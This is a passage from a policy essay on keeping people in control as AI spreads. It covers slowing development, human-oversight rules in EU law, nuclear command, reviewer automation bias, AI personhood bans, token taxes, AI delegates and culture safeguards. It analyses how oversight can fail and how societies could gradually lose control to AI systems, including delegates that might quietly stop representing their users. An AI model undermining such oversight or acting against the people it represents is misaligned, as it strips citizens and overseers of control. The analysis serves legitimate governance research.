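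A slower pace also gives slow-moving institutions more time to respond. If a new generation of models arrives every year instead of every six months, a council with a four-year term faces four generations instead of eight, and has twice as long to find out what each has changed. In Korinek and Suh's model, slower automation gives investment time to keep up, which supports wages. People who wanted to resist would also have longer to organise while employers and governments still needed their work.

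An unnecessary slowdown is also easier to correct than a mistaken decision to continue. Governments can lift the slowdown and developers can resume, although some years of benefits will have been lost and people will have died because medicines were delayed. If a city has lost the people who knew how to run it, repealing a law will not bring them back.

Many people seem willing to accept the drawbacks of slowing AI development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow it (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a campaign led by online video creators, asks for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety, which announced the campaign's launch in its newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign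 White House Accord*, 2026), plans to take the campaign's signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

International agreement is the hardest part of slowing AI development. A slowdown in the United States alone would let foreign developers catch up, and governments would need a way to check each other's compliance. Competition law also makes it risky for American companies to agree among themselves to slow down, which is why Amodei wants government support for some kinds of coordination. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it does not limit what either country may build.

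If those obstacles were overcome, a slowdown would help most in the parts of society where people are waiting for better models before delegating more to AI. Where today's models are already good enough, only the organisations that use them, or the laws that govern those organisations, can keep people involved in decisions.

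## Rules to keep people in economic and political decisions

Laws can require organisations that use AI to keep people involved, whatever models developers release. Some existing laws reserve decisions for people or deny AI systems legal rights. Researchers have also proposed taxing AI, sharing out its profits and giving citizens new ways to influence governments.

### Human oversight in European law

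Human oversight is a legal or organisational requirement that a person be able to understand, check, override or stop an AI system. The EU AI Act requires it for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that selects job applicants, assesses borrowers or helps decide who gets public benefits. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and reverse its output, and stop it safely. If a system identifies people remotely, such as by their faces, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

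These duties do not apply yet. They were due to cover hiring, credit and benefits systems from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than expected. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

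The amendments also removed machinery from the rules that apply directly. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping into its path. In this example, the emergency brake does not engage, and no record shows why. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the separate law on machinery.

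In the hypothetical city, Article 14 would cover the system that ranks job applicants. It would probably not cover the budgeting and patrol-scheduling systems, because budgeting is not on the high-risk list and the policing entries concern assessments of individual people. Even for hiring, the article is meant to prevent harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the city could comply in full while its staff lost the ability to hire without the system.

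Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has prohibited decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* explains that the ban applies even if the person never objects. The main exceptions are decisions made with the person's explicit consent, decisions necessary for a contract, and decisions authorised by another law.

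A company might try to escape the ban by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends. European courts have made this harder. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic role in dismissing certain drivers. Later that year, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to an €825 million fine on Uber. European privacy regulators will jointly examine automated recruitment in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

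Article 22 may change, however. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment that would replace the prohibition with permission under certain conditions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise among the member states appeared to drop this idea. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but that the European Parliament had yet to settle its own. Britain has already replaced its version of Article 22 with a looser one, whose strictest limits cover decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

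### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections. Agreement was probably easier here than it would be for decisions where AI saves money, because neither leader had an obvious reason to want a machine to decide.

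The statement covers the decision but not the information behind it. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged this a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. If AI systems detected a launch, confirmed it and ranked the possible responses, a president would still make the decision but might have no independent reason to doubt the warning. Britain, France and the United States had made a broader commitment in 2022, to keep people involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out such a decision.

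### A reviewer with 48 seconds

Suppose a benefits office gives one reviewer 600 AI recommendations in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 48 seconds for each if the reviewer takes no breaks. If 2% of the recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who catches 30% of the errors will miss about 8 of the 12. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants caught close to 30% of the errors that required knowing the rules.

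The reviewer could even make the results worse. Wrongly overturning only 1% of the 588 correct recommendations would add about six errors. The office would then make about 14 errors per shift, compared with 12 without review.

Spending four minutes on each case would take five reviewers instead of one. If they caught 60% of the errors, about five errors a day would still get through. The office would have to decide whether catching three or four more errors a day was worth four more salaries, and the answer would differ between parking permits and disability payments.

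Article 14 requires suppliers to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, but it sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. An office with a well-designed screen, a trained reviewer and a working stop button might therefore comply even if the reviewer missed most errors.

A practitioner quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. He argues that oversight rules can also legitimise faulty systems. An agency can answer its critics by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the blame may then fall on the clerk who had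 48 seconds to decide instead of on the managers who bought the system.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and get democratic approval. The benefits office would have to test its reviewers and publish the 30% figure before the system affected anyone. One approval would not be enough to prevent passive loss, though, because reviewers who pass the test in year one might have lost their skills by year ten.

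Green's criticism applies less to a right to challenge a decision. A rejected applicant knows the facts of the case, has a strong reason to find the error and can spend days on it. Legal challenges of this kind helped end Robodebt. But people rarely appeal against mistakes in their favour, and many who lose a small payment will not appeal either.

### Can AI own property or run a company?

Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI systems' ownership of assets and participation in markets. These restrictions would be easiest to introduce before AI systems own property. At present they generally cannot own anything, because the law does not recognise them as persons.

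At least three US states have passed laws against legal personhood for AI. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. Utah's 2024 law bars government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI and a similar list of things, including land and bodies of water. These lists suggest that legislators were at least as worried about campaigns for the rights of rivers and lakes as they were about AI.

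Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, is much more detailed. As introduced, it would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property, marrying, or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. People and companies would be responsible for harm caused by their AI. Unlike the laws in those three states, it will lapse unless the legislature passes it by 31 December 2026, when the current session ends.

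Such laws would stop an AI system from opening a bank account in its own name, but a company can already own the account and let the system decide how to use it. Kulveit and colleagues cite Leggett's observation that American companies have many of the legal rights of people, including the right to fund political activity. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, put software in charge through its operating agreement and then withdraw, leaving a company with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this, and in practice it may be simpler to keep a human owner who never intervenes.

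Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, already requires every company director to be a human being. But if one person were the director of 500 AI-run companies, each making 40 major decisions a year, they would have only six minutes for each decision in a working year of 2,000 hours. A limit on directorships would help. India generally allows a person no more than 20, which would leave two and a half hours per decision in this example. The director would still need enough knowledge to reject a bad proposal.

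Denying AI legal personhood also has drawbacks. If an AI agent had its own legal status, assets and insurance, its victims could sue it without first proving which developer or user was at fault. Under the Ohio bill, victims could be compensated only if courts can identify a responsible person who can afford to pay. A permanent ban would also settle in advance whether some future AI systems have interests that deserve protection.

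### Taxing AI use

Most governments rely heavily on taxing work, so automation could reduce their revenue just as more people needed support. Irwin, Wu and Barez use a formula from Korinek and Lockwood (2025) to show the size of the problem. Let *α* be the share of national income that goes to capital, and let *ε* measure how much taxable work shrinks as taxes on it rise. The most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of GDP, is

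(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)).

For example, if *ε* is 0.5, this maximum is 46% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income, but less than 10% when capital receives 90%.

Irwin and colleagues propose to replace some of the lost revenue with a token tax. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and produces. AI companies commonly charge by the token. A 10% tax on $1 of use would raise 10 cents. The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, so a company could not avoid it by moving its data centres. Countries without leading AI companies would also receive revenue.

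Collecting the tax depends on an honest count of tokens. Under the proposal, the cloud company that runs a model would first check the count from outside. If that failed, the tax authority would charge a standard amount for that type of model, much as Norway uses standard oil prices to prevent tax evasion. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model produced its output. Irwin and colleagues accept that only this last method, the most intrusive, would work today.

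If a company ran a freely available model on its own computers, no cloud provider would count its tokens. The proposal includes an international register of advanced chips to address this, which would require far more cooperation than an ordinary sales tax. The United States might also retaliate, since it threatened tariffs when European countries taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues therefore recommend that groups of countries act together.

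A more basic problem is that the tax would apply only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. A chatbot sold by one business to another would be exempt, so a bank that replaced its clerks with AI would apparently pay nothing, even though the replacement of workers is a main reason for the tax.

A 10% tax might also raise too little to replace many wages. Paying each of about 265 million American adults $1,000 a month would cost $3.2 trillion a year. The tax would raise that much only if people spent $32 trillion a year on taxable AI services, roughly the US economy's entire annual output. A higher rate or a broader tax on profits could raise more, but would give companies more reason to avoid the tax.

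### Income or bargaining power?

Workers have bargaining power because they can withhold labour that others need, but someone who receives a monthly payment from the government has nothing comparable to withhold. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that a state funded by AI taxes could lose its reason to look after its citizens, as they believe has happened in oil states. A token tax could therefore protect living standards while adding to the dependence that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

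Alaska shows how such a payment can depend on politics. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from an investment fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker, facing a large budget deficit, vetoed about half the money for it. The following year the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend had to go through the normal budget process, so residents had no automatic right to the full amount.

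Alaskans had some power because they could vote. In 1999 more than 80% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government, and politicians have treated the dividend cautiously ever since. The dividend depended on Alaskans' voting power more than it protected that power, so a government that no longer feared elections could cut it much more easily.

Public ownership of AI companies could bring influence as well as income, because shares usually carry votes. A public fund that owned 30% of a company could press it to keep human staff in important roles. However, ministers or fund managers would normally cast those votes. Giving each citizen a share that nobody could buy or confiscate would spread the power more widely, but millions of small shareholders would find it hard to act together, and a later government could still change the law.

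In 2024, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested giving everyone a share of the computing power behind an advanced model, which they could use, sell or give away. If enough people refused to sell their shares, AI companies would have less computing power. But people could withhold their shares only if whoever ran the data centres obeyed them.

Kulveit and colleagues also propose using taxes on AI to subsidise human participation in important sectors. In the hypothetical city, the money could pay 20 sergeants to write some of the patrol schedules, though this would cost more than letting the AI write them all. The sergeants would have to write the schedules themselves, because merely approving the AI's schedules would preserve their incomes but not their skills. Unlike a cash payment, the subsidised work would maintain skills that give the council an alternative to the AI, and it would keep the sergeants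 in a position to refuse an unlawful order.

### AI delegates and faster democracy

People could also use AI to increase their influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates, which would represent people's interests faithfully and act fast enough to keep up with other AI systems. A resident's delegate might read the city's 400-page draft budget overnight, find that it would cut her late-night bus, and file an objection before the deadline.

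If 100,000 residents did this, the council could not read all the objections and would probably use another AI system to summarise them, so one set of AI systems would be responding to another. The residents might still get better buses, but the company that supplied most of the delegates could influence thousands of objections through one default setting. A resident who never checked her delegate would also not know whether it still represented her. She could ask it to show her ten of its positions each month, chosen at random, and correct any she disagreed with.

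AI could also help people reach agreement faster. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested a system that turns the opinions of a small group into a statement its members might all support. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants generally preferred the system's statements to ones written by human mediators. People still wrote the original opinions and criticised the drafts, so the system saved effort without replacing their judgment. The experiments did not test whether a government would act on the final statements.

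In 2015, Taiwan's vTaiwan project held a public discussion about Uber, using software that mapped where participants agreed and disagreed. The results helped to shape new rules for ride-hailing, but the government did not have to follow the discussion's conclusions and used the process less in later years.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that direct democracy might make the state more vulnerable to harmful cultural changes. If AI systems led people to want harmful policies, a government that acted on their wishes every week would adopt those policies sooner than one that waited for an election. More frequent votes would help most where people had independent information and time to think.

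### Laws that people can read

A voter who cannot understand a law cannot judge whether to oppose it. Kulveit and colleagues propose holding AI systems or their outputs to high standards of human understandability, so that people can still navigate law, government and science on their own.

The US Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires federal agencies to write clearly in documents such as forms, letters and instructions, but it exempts regulations, and nobody can enforce it in court. A stronger law could require that, before a parliament votes on a bill, a randomly chosen group of citizens and junior officials apply it to ten invented cases without AI help. If most of them got four or more cases wrong, the drafters would have to rewrite the bill.

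Some well-drafted laws would still fail because their subject is complicated. Simplifying a tax law might also make it treat unusual cases unfairly. AI summaries would be an easier solution, but anyone who read only the summary would have to trust whoever or whatever wrote it. The European Commission places a short summary above the text of Article 14 and warns that the summary is not legally binding.

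### Proposals to protect culture

People may notice when they lose a job or an election, but Sahoo (2026) argues in *Memetic Capture* that they may not notice losing influence over culture, because that loss also changes what they want. Sahoo concludes that governments should set rules before AI dominates culture, since people may not object afterwards.

The proposal begins with an index of human influence over culture. It would combine the share of widely consumed works that people create, the share of decisions about what to promote that people make, the extent to which people interact with one another instead of with AI, and the diversity of AI-made culture. The index is a weighted average,

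*I* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*π*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*π*<sub>2</sub> + *w*<sub>3</sub>*π*<sub>3</sub> + *w*<sub>4</sub>*π*<sub>4</sub>,

where each *π* is one of the four measures and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, a 20-point fall in the share of works that people create would disappear from the index if the diversity of AI-made culture rose by 20 points.

Sahoo reduces this problem by requiring a review whenever any measure falls by more than a set amount within 12 months. But if the limit were 5 points, the share of human-made works could fall by 4 points every year, from 80% to 40% in a decade, without causing a review. Also comparing each measure with its level in a fixed starting year would catch such gradual declines.

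Citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot with guaranteed places for different cultural communities, would set binding priorities for regulators. The assemblies would meet in 18-month cycles, which is too slow for AI products, so new kinds of cultural AI would need permission before release. Developers would have to compensate human artists and could not design AI companions that keep people engaged by exploiting their need for company. An international body would monitor the results and could recommend a temporary halt to dangerous products.

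The assemblies could give people a say they now lack over recommendation systems and AI companions. However, requiring permission for new forms of expression would give governments a powerful tool for censorship, and American courts would probably reject much of this requirement under the First Amendment. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that a state with the authority to decide what culture is acceptable could use that power to weaken democratic accountability. The rules on companions and compensation carry less of this risk because they do not require anyone to decide which ideas are healthy.

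### Stopgaps and the advantage of acting early

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to "serve mostly as stopgaps", because the more of AI's benefits a limit gives up, the more companies can gain by getting around it. The delay to the EU's rules on high-risk AI partly fits this prediction. Lawmakers cited the burden on companies, but late technical standards also played a part.

Countries that limited AI on their own could also fall behind economically. Suppose an economy would grow by 5% a year without limits on AI. If the limits reduced growth to 4.5%, the economy would be 9% smaller after 20 years than without them, and if they reduced growth to 2%, it would be 44% smaller. A country could probably tolerate the smaller loss, but with the larger one, the states that had kept the least human influence might end up with the richest economies. A country acting alone could therefore sustain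 narrow rules, such as reserving military command for people or requiring trained backup staff in essential services, more easily than a ban on AI in management.

Rules that only delay a loss of control can still be useful. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates institutions that neglect long-term problems and lose the ability to govern without AI. In the simulation, common safeguards, such as ways to contest decisions, delayed the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but did not prevent it. These numbers come from equations that Sahoo chose, so they are not a forecast. A real delay of ten years or more would cover at least two national elections in most democracies.

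Sahoo proposes accepting some inefficiency on purpose. The constitution would protect the budgets of institutions that plan for the long term, and people would have to deliberate on the most important decisions because the ability to do so fades without practice. The hypothetical city could require a two-thirds vote to cut its budget for training sergeants. This would protect the training from a council looking for quick savings, but it would also limit what a newly elected majority could change.

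Voters probably have more power to pass such rules now than they would after automation. Governments still need their taxes and labour, and few companies yet depend on income from the most worrying uses. A ban on robotic riot police would face less lobbying if it were passed before any large manufacturer depended on selling them. Irwin and colleagues argue similarly for passing token taxes while governments still have a reason to care about citizens, although they propose collecting the tax only once AI profits have become very large.

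Early laws can regulate the wrong things. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. A parliament could also repeal an early law once its citizens had less power to object. A government could cut a guaranteed income, for example, without losing anything it needed. A law requiring the police, army and tax offices to keep enough trained people to run without AI would be harder to undo, because those people could refuse to help a government that tried to rule without the public's consent.
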